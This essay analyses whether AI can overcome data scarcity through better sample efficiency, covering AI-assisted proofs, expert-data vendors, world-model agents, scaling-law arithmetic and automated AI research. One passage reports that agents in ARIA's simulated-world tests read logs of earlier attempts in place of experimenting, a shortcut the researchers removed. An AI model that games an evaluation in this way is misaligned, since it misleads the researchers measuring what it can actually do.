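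Proving the Riemann hypothesis took more human guidance. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge started the search in an easier area of mathematics, then moved to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says Claude made a key suggestion near the end. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a program checks that each step follows from earlier ones. Two organisations that work on Lean, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, endorsed the proof a day after the announcement. Alpöge had no conventional paper to show, and Harrison Dupré reports that the proof is more than 250,000 pages long.

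None of these accounts credits a result to a larger collection of text or to an overlooked document. Mathematicians had access to the same literature for decades without finding the proofs, so reading it was not enough. But the models didn't start from the axioms alone. Mullainathan called the Erdős result a real conceptual advance, and told *Nature* that the AI had introduced some small new abstractions while combining ideas already in the literature. Wide reading seems to have supplied the existing ideas, and reasoning and search seem to have found the new combination. How much reading was necessary is unknown, because nobody has trained a model without most of the relevant mathematics and given it the same problem.

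A model that goes beyond its training text will also produce falsehoods, so checking its claims matters. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) analyzes this problem with an old statistical rule, the Good–Turing estimate. If a sample contains 1,000 mentions of facts, and 200 of them are the only mention of their fact, the chance that the next mention is of an unseen fact is about 20%. Kalai and Vempala (2024) had shown that, for facts that follow no pattern, a model with well-calibrated probabilities will produce falsehoods at about this rate. Discoveries, like these falsehoods, are absent from the training text. The 2026 paper places discoveries on a narrow frontier of plausible conjectures, and proves that even this frontier doesn't fully separate them from errors.

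In mathematics, a program can separate correct proofs from incorrect ones. Anthropic reports that in a second project, Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians had already proved the theorem, so Claude did not discover that it was true. But computer checking lets people trust a proof that is too long for any of them to read in full.

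### Where new observations have to decide

In physics, this advantage stops at working out what follows from known theories, which resembles mathematics. *The New York Times* reported in late 2026 that Suvrat Raju and Praneeth Netrapalli had collected 50 unpublished problems of this kind, each of which would take an expert about a day. OpenAI's Astra model got 49 right. On several of them, its answer at first differed from the expert's, and the experts then found mistakes in their own calculations.

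Choosing between theories, however, requires observations. Marcela Carena, who directs the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics in Canada, told the newspaper that a theory can be perfectly consistent and still not describe the real universe. Physicists need telescopes and particle accelerators to find out whether it does, and a model would need them too.

Biology depends on observation even more heavily. A patient's response to a drug can't be derived from a short list of axioms, and it depends on many parts of the body that nobody has measured. The articles on fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome made Swanson's hypothesis plausible, but they would have read the same if fish oil had done nothing for the patients. A better reasoner could have ranked that hypothesis more accurately among its rivals, and perhaps avoided some failed trials, but a trial would still have been needed to find out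 whether fish oil worked.

History falls in between, since the evidence already exists but historians haven't worked through all of it. Breen (2026), in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, used GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 to trace alchemical knowledge and decode letters from the seventeenth century. Breen, a historian, expects many advances if historians work with such models, which he did not expect a year earlier. He thinks the models do best when the documents are fully digitised and someone can clearly prove or disprove the answer. Historians can usually check a decoded letter this way, because a wrong key produces nonsense, but they usually can't clearly prove or disprove an explanation of why a war began.

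### Learning from an agent's own experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, think human text can't improve AI much more. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that models have absorbed, or soon will, most of the high-quality human data that could improve them. New theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs, they say, lie outside that data. To reach them, they argue, an agent has to act in an environment, observe what happens, and learn from the results over a long period.

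Silver and Sutton also argue that an agent that imitates human reasoning would inherit human mistakes. An agent trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago might explain them by Newton's mechanics. People moved from one explanation to the next by making predictions and comparing them with what they saw, and Silver and Sutton expect that an agent would have to do the same.

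Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving theorems. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. Proof search counts as experience under this definition, so the results of 2026 support their argument. But the same results weaken the claim that human text is nearly exhausted, because much of the progress came from combining ideas that mathematicians had already published. That claim is better supported for imitating what people wrote than for working out what it implies.

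Models can already learn from their own actions when an environment responds quickly, as GPT-6 Astra did in ARC-AGI-3. The British research agency ARIA (2026) tests a kind of learning closer to science by placing agents in simulated worlds where they have to discover hidden rules through experiments. In early runs, some agents with access to old logs tried to read about previous attempts instead of experimenting. This was a sensible shortcut, but the researchers had to remove it to measure how well agents learn from experiments.

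Outside simulations, experience is slow and expensive to collect. A proof checker can check thousands of attempts in a day, whereas an agent that ran six-week medical trials one after another would finish about eight in a year. Running the trials in parallel would take less time but require just as many patients. Sample efficiency therefore matters more for this kind of data than for web text, because a learner that needed ten trials to reach a conclusion might be useful, while one that needed a thousand would not.

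## Skills that text does not record

Ordinary work raises the same difficulty as medical trials, because people do most of it without writing down how. Even training on the whole web gives a model a lot of advice about negotiating but few complete negotiations. More sample-efficient learning can't recover records that nobody made, but it can reduce how many new ones a developer has to collect.

### Writing about a task and records of the task

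Public code is the same kind of text that employers pay programmers to write, so a model that learns to predict programs also learns to write them. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, also records how programs were developed, keeping each change and much of the discussion around it. In *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, von Werra counts 28 million public repositories there, with over a billion saved changes and 500 million accepted proposals for changes a year.

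A negotiation handbook might advise a buyer to let the seller name a price first. To practise negotiating, a model would need the offers in order, what each side would have accepted, and how the deal turned out. Courts sometimes release e-mails that contain the offers, but negotiators rarely write down what they would have accepted. In science, Von Werra points out, papers report results but leave out most of the failed experiments and discussions that led to them.

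Von Werra thinks this explains why models are much better at some things than others. Early models could write recipes and advertisements, which are plentiful on the web, but were poor at code and mathematics. Models improved at both when developers collected better data, including up to a trillion tokens of mathematics for one Chinese model, some of it synthetic.

The pattern is real, but easy checking could also explain it. Programs can easily check answers in code and mathematics, so it isn't possible to tell from progress in those fields how much is due to plentiful data and how much to easy checking. Von Werra's claim that models show no notable signs of generalization is also hard to defend now that GPT-6 Astra can learn an unfamiliar game in fewer actions than most people.

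### Reed's argument

Tom Reed uses the same distinction to argue that AI companies could automate their own research and still not quickly produce systems that surpass people at everything. His argument, set out by Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, has five steps:

1. Nobody gets good at most tasks without practice.
2. AI companies lack the data that models would need to practise most tasks.
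3. Greater sample efficiency can't help where the relevant data doesn't exist.
4. Simulations can't supply the data.
5. The data will therefore come only from using models throughout the economy.

To show that models need practice, Reed cites Mechanize, a company that builds practice tasks for them. Mechanize describes an engineer spending a week on each task to fix one failure seen in a leading model. Spending that long would make little sense if practice on one task carried over to most others. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are consistent with Reed's view, since the model practised by trying actions and seeing the results. But it needed very little practice, and the argument depends on how much a model needs.

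To support the claim that the data is missing, Reed asks how good models would be at coding if the internet had never existed. He guesses that reaching today's level would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most tasks are like coding without the internet. "There is no Github for closing a Series B", he writes, referring to a funding round for a young company. His other example is Dominion, a card game with plenty of strategy advice online, which he says Claude isn't great at. He gives no test results, and a current model might do much better after some practice.

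Data that doesn't exist and data that AI companies can't get call for different remedies, though Reed treats them as nearly the same thing. There may be no record of which drone design would help Ukraine most. Much office work, however, already takes place in e-mails, spreadsheets and documents, which employers keep private.

Suppose standard training needs 10,000 examples of a skill. A method that is 100 times more efficient could teach the skill from 100 examples, and one that is 10,000 times more efficient could teach it from a single example. If no examples exist, no improvement in efficiency is enough, because the method would still need some.

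However, the supply is rarely worth exactly zero, because models can learn something from related data. Suppose there are a million recorded sales calls, and each is worth a ten-thousandth of a full record of a negotiation for learning to negotiate. Together they are worth 100 full records, so a hundredfold gain in sample efficiency is again enough. Reed's conclusion holds only if the value of related data is close to zero, and he doesn't estimate that value.

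### Whether simulation can supply the data

One of Reed's two reasons why simulated practice would fail is that a company couldn't tell whether its models were really improving. His title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. He notes that even in coding, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a test built from real software problems. Scores for running a restaurant would presumably be even less reliable.

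This is a good reason to distrust scores, but a developer doesn't need every score to be perfectly accurate. People can check a sample of the scores and correct the grader when it is wrong. That takes some contact with the real task, but much less than collecting every example from it.

Reed's other reason, which comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that what customers will buy isn't stored anywhere for a model to learn, because it emerges only when millions of people make their choices. Reed compares this to Twilight Imperium, a board game that lasts about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning alone, and his plans stop matching the game within about five minutes.

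He is right about particular facts, such as whether people will want a certain product, but his argument is weaker for skills. A good negotiator doesn't know what a new client wants either, and finds out by asking. A model could practise asking with simulated clients who have varied hidden preferences, even if none of them matched a real client. The practice would be more useful the more the simulated clients behaved like people.

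Companies already build simulated workplaces for models to practise in. Deeptune, a start-up, spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for this purpose. Mercor, which sells training data, recently bought Deeptune. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that models lack knowledge of both how people do a task and how a particular company does it. A copy of an accounting program can help models learn how people do the task, but each company has to supply its own policies and standards.

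### How companies make the missing data

Reed's conclusion that the data must come from use in the economy resembles Silver and Sutton's view that agents must learn from experience. Reed admits in a footnote that an AI company could instead recreate parts of the economy, for example by building factories and paying workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. On a smaller scale, companies already pay people to produce records of their work.

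In a demonstration, an expert does a task and explains each step, and the model learns to reproduce the steps. The tasks are very specific. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel mentions job advertisements seeking specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files and lawyers to write realistic merger papers.

Many tasks have no single right answer, so experts also write scoring guides, called rubrics. A rubric for a report on a company for sale might award points for finding a hidden debt and deduct them for inventing a figure. Another model can then use the rubric to score thousands of attempts.

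Reinforcement learning turns a task and a way of scoring attempts at it into many examples. In GRPO, a common method, the model attempts the same task many times, and the training program compares each score with the average. Suppose 10 attempts out of 1,000 succeed and score 1, and the rest score 0. The average is 0.01. Each success scores 0.99 above the average, so training makes that attempt much more likely. Each failure scores only 0.01 below the average, so training makes it slightly less likely. If all 1,000 attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing.

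Patel describes this as a kind of synthetic data generation: the developer uses computing power to find good attempts, then trains the model on them. A model can therefore learn a skill that nobody has recorded, as long as it sometimes succeeds and the scores are reliable. This is an important exception to Reed's claim about simulation, but it does not cover tasks whose results nobody can judge quickly.

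Companies that sell expert data have grown quickly. Mercor has a network of more than five million experts, and in November 2026 it raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation. Qiezi (2026), in an article for the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi, cites a report by *The Information* that Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that build AI models, and Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors.

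Mercor's revenue reached an annual rate of $2 billion in June, according to *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026). The research firm Sacra estimates $3 billion by the end of October, including what Mercor pays its experts, up from $760 million at the end of 2025.

The size of the whole market is much less certain. *Feeding the machine* reports a rough estimate from investors and industry insiders that AI companies spent over $10 billion on such data in 2025, and that about five companies accounted for nearly all of it. Mercor's growth suggests a higher figure for 2026, although some of that growth may have come from taking business from rivals. Chinese developers also buy from American suppliers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a *Forbes* estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with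 these suppliers.

Paying for data doesn't guarantee that it will be useful. The Chinese business publication Z Finance (2026) describes an order worth 5 million yuan that passed through several layers of subcontractors, until the price per item was 1.5 to 3 yuan. Only the first 5% of the items were careful work, and the rest were padding. Large buyers now train models with and without each supplier's data to see whether it helps, and permanently drop suppliers whose data doesn't.

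AI companies also pay skilled workers for knowledge that businesses won't share, according to *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*. Forethought is less certain about whether companies will share their records than about how long it will take to collect data, because those records may be what gives a company an advantage over competitors. It expects many companies to agree to deals in which a model trained on their records works only for them.

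### How efficiency changes the cost of missing data

A learner as efficient as a person could pick up a skill from a few attempts on the job. This possibility is the most serious difficulty for Reed's argument, because even if the data doesn't exist yet, such a learner wouldn't need much of it.

Z Finance reports that a record of complex work across several programs can sell for about 10,000 yuan, or roughly $1,500. The table uses this price to show how much difference efficiency could make for a skill that takes 10,000 examples to learn with standard training.

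| Gain in efficiency | Examples needed | Cost if 100 already exist | Cost if none exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | $14.9 million | $15 million |
| 10 times | 1,000 | $1.35 million | $1.5 million |
| 100 times | 100 | nothing | $150,000 |
| 1,000 times | 10 | nothing | $15,000 |
| 10,000 times | 1 | nothing | $1,500 |

Reed is right that the last column never reaches zero, but with a thousandfold gain in sample efficiency, teaching a skill that nobody has recorded costs $15,000. A large developer could afford that for thousands of skills.

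Even a $15 million training cost may be acceptable for a common skill. Patel points out that developers can spread the cost of inefficient training over billions of sessions, and $15 million spread over one billion uses is 1.5 cents per use. Efficiency matters more for a skill that only one company needs or that people rarely get to use. A young company may raise a large round of funding only once every year or two, so ten examples would be easy to collect, but 10,000 would require following thousands of companies.

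Reed anticipates this reply and doubts that researchers working only inside a data centre could develop such a learner, because they would have no realistic variety of problems to test it on. Forethought answers that learning methods carry over to new fields much better than trained models do. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but AlphaZero mastered both games with the same learning method. The network design that developers first used for text also works for images and sound. Forethought suggests developing a method on some digital tasks and then testing it on very different ones, such as the online game World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software or complicated government computer systems.

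AlphaZero is weak evidence that a very general learning method can exist, because chess and Go have fixed rules, clear results and unlimited practice. Forethought's better example is people, whose way of learning evolved for life on the savanna but also works for string theory, which shows that such a method can exist. Finding one would be easier for a company that could also test it on real work, and AI companies have plenty of their own, as well as customers.

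Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would record over 300 years of experience. At 2,000 working hours a year, this is more than 600,000 hours, which is far more than a person needs to learn almost any job but might still be too little for current methods. Patel notes that millions of hours of demonstrations haven't been enough for robots to learn complex, open-ended tasks, although a person can learn to operate a robot arm remotely within hours.

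### Practising inside a learned model

Some programs already learn from far fewer real attempts than ordinary reinforcement learning needs. They learn to predict what their actions will do, then use those predictions to practise or plan. EfficientZero V2, a leading example, trained on only about two hours of play for each of 26 Atari games.

As Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *EfficientZero V2*, the program learns as follows:

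1. It turns each screen into a compact description, and learns to predict the next description and the reward that would follow each action.
2. Before acting, it samples several actions, uses its predictions to look ahead, and spends most of its effort on the promising ones.
3. It trains itself to choose what this search recommended, so that its first guesses improve.
4. It goes back over earlier play with its latest predictions, so it can learn more from experience it already has.

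Its median score over the 26 games was 1.29 and its mean was 2.43, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the human benchmark scores 1. The median is the better guide because two games, Breakout and Demon Attack, account for over 40% of the mean. It scored zero in Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road.

A rival program called BBF reached a mean of 2.25 without planning with a learned model. It did this by using a larger network and training more often on its past experience. Its median was only 0.92, however, so planning seems to have helped on the typical game.

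Minecraft is a harder test, because a player has to gather materials and make a series of tools before mining a diamond. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that an earlier program, DreamerV3, was the first to find diamonds from scratch without human data. It played for 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours at the game's usual speed.

Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned without playing the real game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) gave it 2,541 hours of recordings by paid players. It learned to predict how the picture changes after each mouse movement or key press, then practised on its own predictions of the game. Across 1,000 one-hour test games, it made a stone pickaxe in over 90% and an iron one in 29%, but found diamonds in only 0.7%. Experienced players find a diamond in about 20 minutes.

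Dreamer 4 did much better than an earlier program called VPT, which had learned from 270,000 hours of video, about 100 times as much as Dreamer 4 used. Part of this gain came from better records and newer training methods rather than from imagined practice. VPT learned from YouTube videos in which another program had guessed the players' actions, and a modern program that only imitated the paid players' recorded actions also beat VPT.

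In another experiment, Hafner and colleagues gave the model all the video but recorded actions for only 100 hours of it. On one measure, those recorded actions improved the model's accuracy 85% as much as the full set did, and on another they improved it just as much. Video of someone working is therefore a useful partial record, even without their exact movements. If the same is true outside Minecraft, developers might need detailed records of only a small share of the work.

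### Why language models rarely learn this way

In coding and mathematics, developers have little reason to replace the real environment with a learned model of it. Running a program or checking a proof usually takes little compute and gives the exact result, while a model's prediction could be wrong. Reinforcement learning for language models therefore relies mainly on attempts in the real environment.

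In negotiation, a learned model would be more useful but is harder to build. It would have to predict how the other side responds, and learning that takes records of negotiations. Dreamer 4 was trained on thousands of hours of recordings of the game it was learning to play. Practising in a learned model gets more out of the experience a developer already has, but building the model requires some real experience first.

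Errors also build up over time. Wang and colleagues derive an upper limit on the error in their program's estimates, and that limit rises with the errors in its predictions. Dreamer 4's memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in its predicted inventory sometimes change for no reason. A negotiation can last for weeks, and an early mistake about what the other side wants could make every later prediction useless. Atari games also have a small set of possible actions and a visible score, while a negotiator can say almost anything and may not learn for years whether the deal was good.

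Language models can already learn how an environment works and use that to plan when they can write down its rules, as GPT-6 Astra did for the games in ARC-AGI-3. People don't follow such simple rules, but a language model has learned a lot about people from text and can practice negotiating by playing both sides. Tests with real people would still be needed to show whether this practice makes it a better negotiator.

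## How far greater sample efficiency would change AI forecasts

A gain in sample efficiency reduces the amount of text developers need, but that amount keeps growing as they buy more chips. The gain therefore delays the data shortage, and the length of the delay depends on the size of the gain and how fast computing power grows. A sudden gain could also make models abruptly more capable.

### How long a gain postpones the shortage

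By the Chinchilla rule, the text a developer needs grows with the square root of its computing power. Suppose computing for the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, so that the need for text doubles. A method that needs a tenth as much text then lets the developer keep improving its models at the old pace for another 3.3 years before text runs short. A thousandfold gain lasts 10 years and a millionfold gain 20. In general, with a data-efficiency multiple of M and computing that grows g-fold a year, the postponement in years is

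2 × ln M / ln g

The actual rate has been about fivefold, and Epoch AI puts the 90% interval at fourfold to sixfold.

| Yearly growth in computing | Yearly growth in text needed | Tenfold gain | Thousandfold gain | Millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 1.6-fold | 5.0 years | 15 years | 30 years |
| 4-fold | 2.0-fold | 3.3 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 5-fold | 2.2-fold | 2.9 years | 8.6 years | 17 years |
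| 6-fold | 2.4-fold | 2.6 years | 7.7 years | 15 years |

Training datasets have grown at close to the rate the square-root rule predicts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they have grown 2.5-fold a year on average, slightly faster than the 2.2-fold the rule gives for fivefold annual growth in computing.

The table includes a 2.5-fold row because growth may slow, which would make every gain last longer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* points out that the top AI companies may soon hold a much larger share of the world's AI chips. After that, they could expand only about as fast as chip production, which now grows 2.5-fold a year.

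If training compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold gain in sample efficiency would move the median forecast of a text shortage from 2028 to about 2031. A thousandfold gain would move it to about 2037, when training would have to use a million times as much compute as in 2028. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a run that costs $100 million today would cost nearly $5 trillion after the 8.6 years that compute would take to grow a millionfold. Developers would run out of money before they ran out of general text, so a thousandfold gain would in practice end the shortage, while a tenfold gain would only delay it.

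### A one-off multiple and a better exponent

These calculations treat the gain in sample efficiency as a fixed multiple. In the Chinchilla scaling law, where the data term is B/D^β, a tenfold gain has the same effect as ten times more text at any dataset size D. The amount of text needed therefore drops once, by a factor of ten, and then grows at the same rate as before.

A method with a larger exponent β would save more as datasets grew. Suppose a new method only matches standard training at a billion tokens but raises β from 0.28 to 0.35. To do as well as a standard model trained on D tokens, it needs

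10^9 × (D/10^9)^0.8

tokens, because 0.28/0.35 is 0.8. It saves 4-fold at a trillion tokens, 8-fold at 33 trillion and 16-fold at 1,000 trillion. With computing growing fivefold a year, its need for text would grow 1.9-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold.

Such a method would be easy to miss because it has no advantage at a billion tokens, and contests like BabyLM and Slowrun use less text than that. Kim and colleagues' ensembles, the best-measured method so far, appear to reduce the text needed only by a fixed factor.

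The clearest case of a better exponent is for computing rather than text. Nearly all current language models use a network design called the transformer, which replaced an older one called the LSTM from 2017 onwards. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models of both designs. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computing to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They estimate that its advantage was 77-fold at 2017 computing budgets and several hundredfold at 2023 budgets. Most of this benefit came years after the transformer was invented, as developers built bigger models.

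### Whether past progress came from data or algorithms

The standard estimate of past progress comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They fitted a statistical model to over 200 language models and found that the computing needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, which adds up to a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. This gain appears to come from a long series of discoveries that one could expect to continue.

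Gundlach and colleagues could not find that many discoveries. When they removed improvements from small models one at a time and then together, the combined gain was 7.9-fold, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7-fold. They could account for a 3,360-fold gain at 2023 budgets, and 88% of it (on a logarithmic scale) came from the transformer and the switch to the Chinchilla rule, which was worth 3.7-fold.

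The switch to Chinchilla scaling reduced the computing needed by training on more text, so it isn't evidence that models learn more from each page. The size of the transformer's contribution is uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues' largest model had 29 million parameters, and they extrapolated to amounts of computing thousands of times larger than any they tested.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measured the contribution of data directly. Patel and Han took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of them, and scored the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Moving from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one cut the computing needed 12-fold, while moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one cut it 3.7-fold. Changing both cut it about 15-fold, far less than the 44-fold cut expected if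 the two gains multiplied.

Better data in this experiment mostly means better selection. The 2019 dataset held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 dataset holds pages picked from a scrape of the whole web by a program trained to find those that most improve a model. Selection makes the average token more useful, but it throws text away. If a filter keeps a tenth of the pages and the average token becomes three times as useful, the developer needs less computing, but the kept pages are less useful in total than the full set.

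Patel and Han warn that selection may matter less for large models, which can also store mediocre material, and that better recipes mainly make very large runs possible. Their models were tiny, and their questions may favour the kind of text that recent filters select. Still, Millidge (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, writing from experience that better data has helped far more than most of the algorithmic changes of recent years.

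Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, estimates that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla switch, changes to the core learning method have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. As a check, he considers nanochat, which matches the 2019 model GPT-2 but costs $73 to train instead of about $43,000. He splits this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. He chose these factors to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible.

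Few studies separate savings in data from savings in computing. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that new image-recognition algorithms had mostly saved computing rather than data. For language models, the researchers who made the 22,000-fold estimate found that new algorithms had mostly saved data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this weak evidence because small changes to the fitting procedure could reverse the result.

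There is therefore little reason to expect a large gain from steady progress. Patel and Han's recipes improved by 24% a year, and Byrnes's estimate is 30%. Even if all of that improvement reduced the amount of text needed, the need for text would still grow 70% to 80% a year, and a thousandfold gain would take 26 to 32 years. Better learning can end the shortage soon only if it improves faster than it has so far.

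One recent result suggests the trend may be changing. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a model that predicts unseen code, research papers and mathematical reasoning about as well as DeepSeek's larger model, despite using about one-fiftieth of the computing to train. Magic, a small company that builds coding models, credits tens of changes to the network, the training method and the choice of data. This is hard to reconcile with *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), which concludes that techniques private to one developer contribute only modestly at the frontier. Magic has not published how many tokens it used, so outsiders can't tell how much text the changes save.

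### What forecasters conclude from the human gap

People learn from far less data than models do, and forecasters draw very different conclusions from this. Steven Byrnes thinks it shows that a much better learning algorithm exists and that someone will find it. He expects that training a human-level system with that algorithm will take about one gaming graphics card and a thousandth of the computing that went into language models in 2022. He also thinks the new method will go from looking unimportant to surpassing people in two years at most.

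The usual objection is that, with so much money at stake, somebody would already have found such an algorithm. Byrnes replied in 2025 that a million-dollar prize had not produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis either, and that even a simple solution can take a long time to find. Alpöge and Claude have since proved the hypothesis, which supports the idea that an old problem can be solved suddenly. But their proof is enormous, so it is not an example of a simple solution that took a long time to find. An AI model also helped to find it, whereas Byrnes expects language models to be no more than useful tools in the search for his algorithm.

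In *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Yarrow Bouchard agrees that current methods lack something fundamental but concludes that general AI is far away, with a chance of well under 1 in 1,000 of arriving by the end of 2032. Bouchard's main example is AlphaStar, which reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II after what Bouchard counts as 60,000 years of play against itself. A professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have had 23 years of practice, less than 1/2,500 as much.

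Bouchard also argues that more computing cannot make up the difference. The essay cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that scaling up reinforcement learning by as much again as developers already have would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. This is a serious objection to relying on more computing, but it doesn't apply to a better algorithm. There, Bouchard argues only that nobody has a particular reason to expect the missing knowledge soon. Uncertainty about when a discovery will come justifies a wide range of dates, but not odds of a thousand to one against its coming in the next seven years.

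AlphaStar is also a poor guide to current models, because it stopped learning when its training ended. Bouchard notes that top players could study it and find ways to beat it. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, worked out unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 as it played them.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thinks the gap matters much less than either of them believes. In a reply to Dwarkesh Patel, he compared the preoccupation with sample efficiency to the career mistake of working on weaknesses instead of strengths. He expects models built with existing methods to be extremely transformative, and says that matching the brain might take $100 trillion of research. Patel answered that if models can be this useful while learning so inefficiently, models that learned as well as people would be far more dangerous and strange. He reasoned that they could also be copied, run faster and trained on much more.

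Lambert's position is the easiest to defend for the next few years. Developers already sell a great deal of work done by models that learn inefficiently, and they can keep paying for examples of common tasks. His position also implies that forecasters can predict large economic effects without assuming any gain in sample efficiency. They do have to assume one to predict that AI will soon do every job, since many jobs have few recorded examples.

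In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel asks whether AI systems that lack human sample efficiency could still do the research that would give it to their successors. He leaves the question open, but complains that people either dismiss the possibility or assume that a godlike machine will simply appear.

### How much AI research AI systems already do

The plan to have sample-inefficient models invent more efficient learning methods is not circular if the research itself requires little learning from scarce data. Much of that research consists of writing code, running experiments and comparing losses, which are well-documented tasks with quick feedback.

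AI systems now do a substantial part of this work. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that by September the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was calling for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

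Outside evaluators have also found an acceleration. In May, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking that AI could greatly speed up research before it did all of it. In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based partly on internal data. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably comes from AI's help with research. Readers cannot fully check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

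If learning methods also improved twice as fast, a yearly gain of 30% would become 69%. A thousandfold gain would then take 13 years instead of 26. The need for text would still grow faster than the savings, so the faster improvement wouldn't be enough by itself to remove the data bottleneck.

Automation may also help more with data than with learning methods. Patel and Han cite AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many past dataset improvements are the kind automated researchers could find by training small models on different selections of text and keeping what works. New learning methods are harder to test this way. Magic found that many changes that improve tiny models don't improve big ones. It now tests each change on three models, the largest using 100 times as much compute as the smallest, and keeps the change only if the trend suggests it will help at full scale.

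Progress can also speed up while each improvement takes more work. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that when machines take over research, each improvement can require less human effort but more total computation. Progress then speeds up as long as human effort is the limit, and slows again once computation becomes the limit.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether such progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. In the model, AI progress helps research by increasing both capability, defined as the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, defined as the research output of each chip. Neither can replace the other, because a million copies of a weak researcher can't do tasks that are beyond it, and a very capable system running on too few chips gets little done.

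For both capability and efficiency, Tadepalli calculates a rate of return, meaning how many times each doubles when cumulative research doubles. Progress accelerates without limit only if both returns are above 1. He estimates a return of 3.45 for capability, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. A return of 1.07 means that doubling cumulative research multiplies the output of each chip by 2.1, just above the doubling required. Progress accelerated without limit in 49% of his simulations. That share was 0% in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

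Efficiency in Tadepalli's model refers to running AI models, not to how much data they need to learn. His model also leaves out data and the computing used for training and experiments, so a shortage of either could stop an acceleration that the model allows. Epoch AI's essay on software progress similarly argues that if the best innovations help mainly in large training runs, a company can't get their full benefit through research alone. The essay still gives a roughly 15% chance that automated research would bring a 100,000-fold gain in software within a year.

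### How a sudden gain could produce a jump in ability

A developer that discovered a much better learning method could retrain a model on the text it already had, in data centres that were already running, so it would not have to wait for more chips or text.

The Chinchilla law gives a rough estimate of the jump. With a data-efficiency multiple of M, D tokens are worth D' = M × D tokens. Training a model with N parameters takes 6 × N × D operations, or 6 × N × D'/M, so the developer can choose its model size and effective number of tokens, D', as if it had M times as much computing power. If computing power grows fivefold a year, a tenfold gain in data efficiency is worth about 1.4 years of growth, a thousandfold gain 4.3 years and a millionfold gain 8.6 years. The developer would get all of that growth at once, with the first full training run.

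The developer can't get both this jump and the full 8.6-year postponement. If the law's two exponents are equal, the developer would make the best use of a thousandfold gain by training a model about 32 times larger on about 32 times less text. This would postpone the shortage by 4.3 years.

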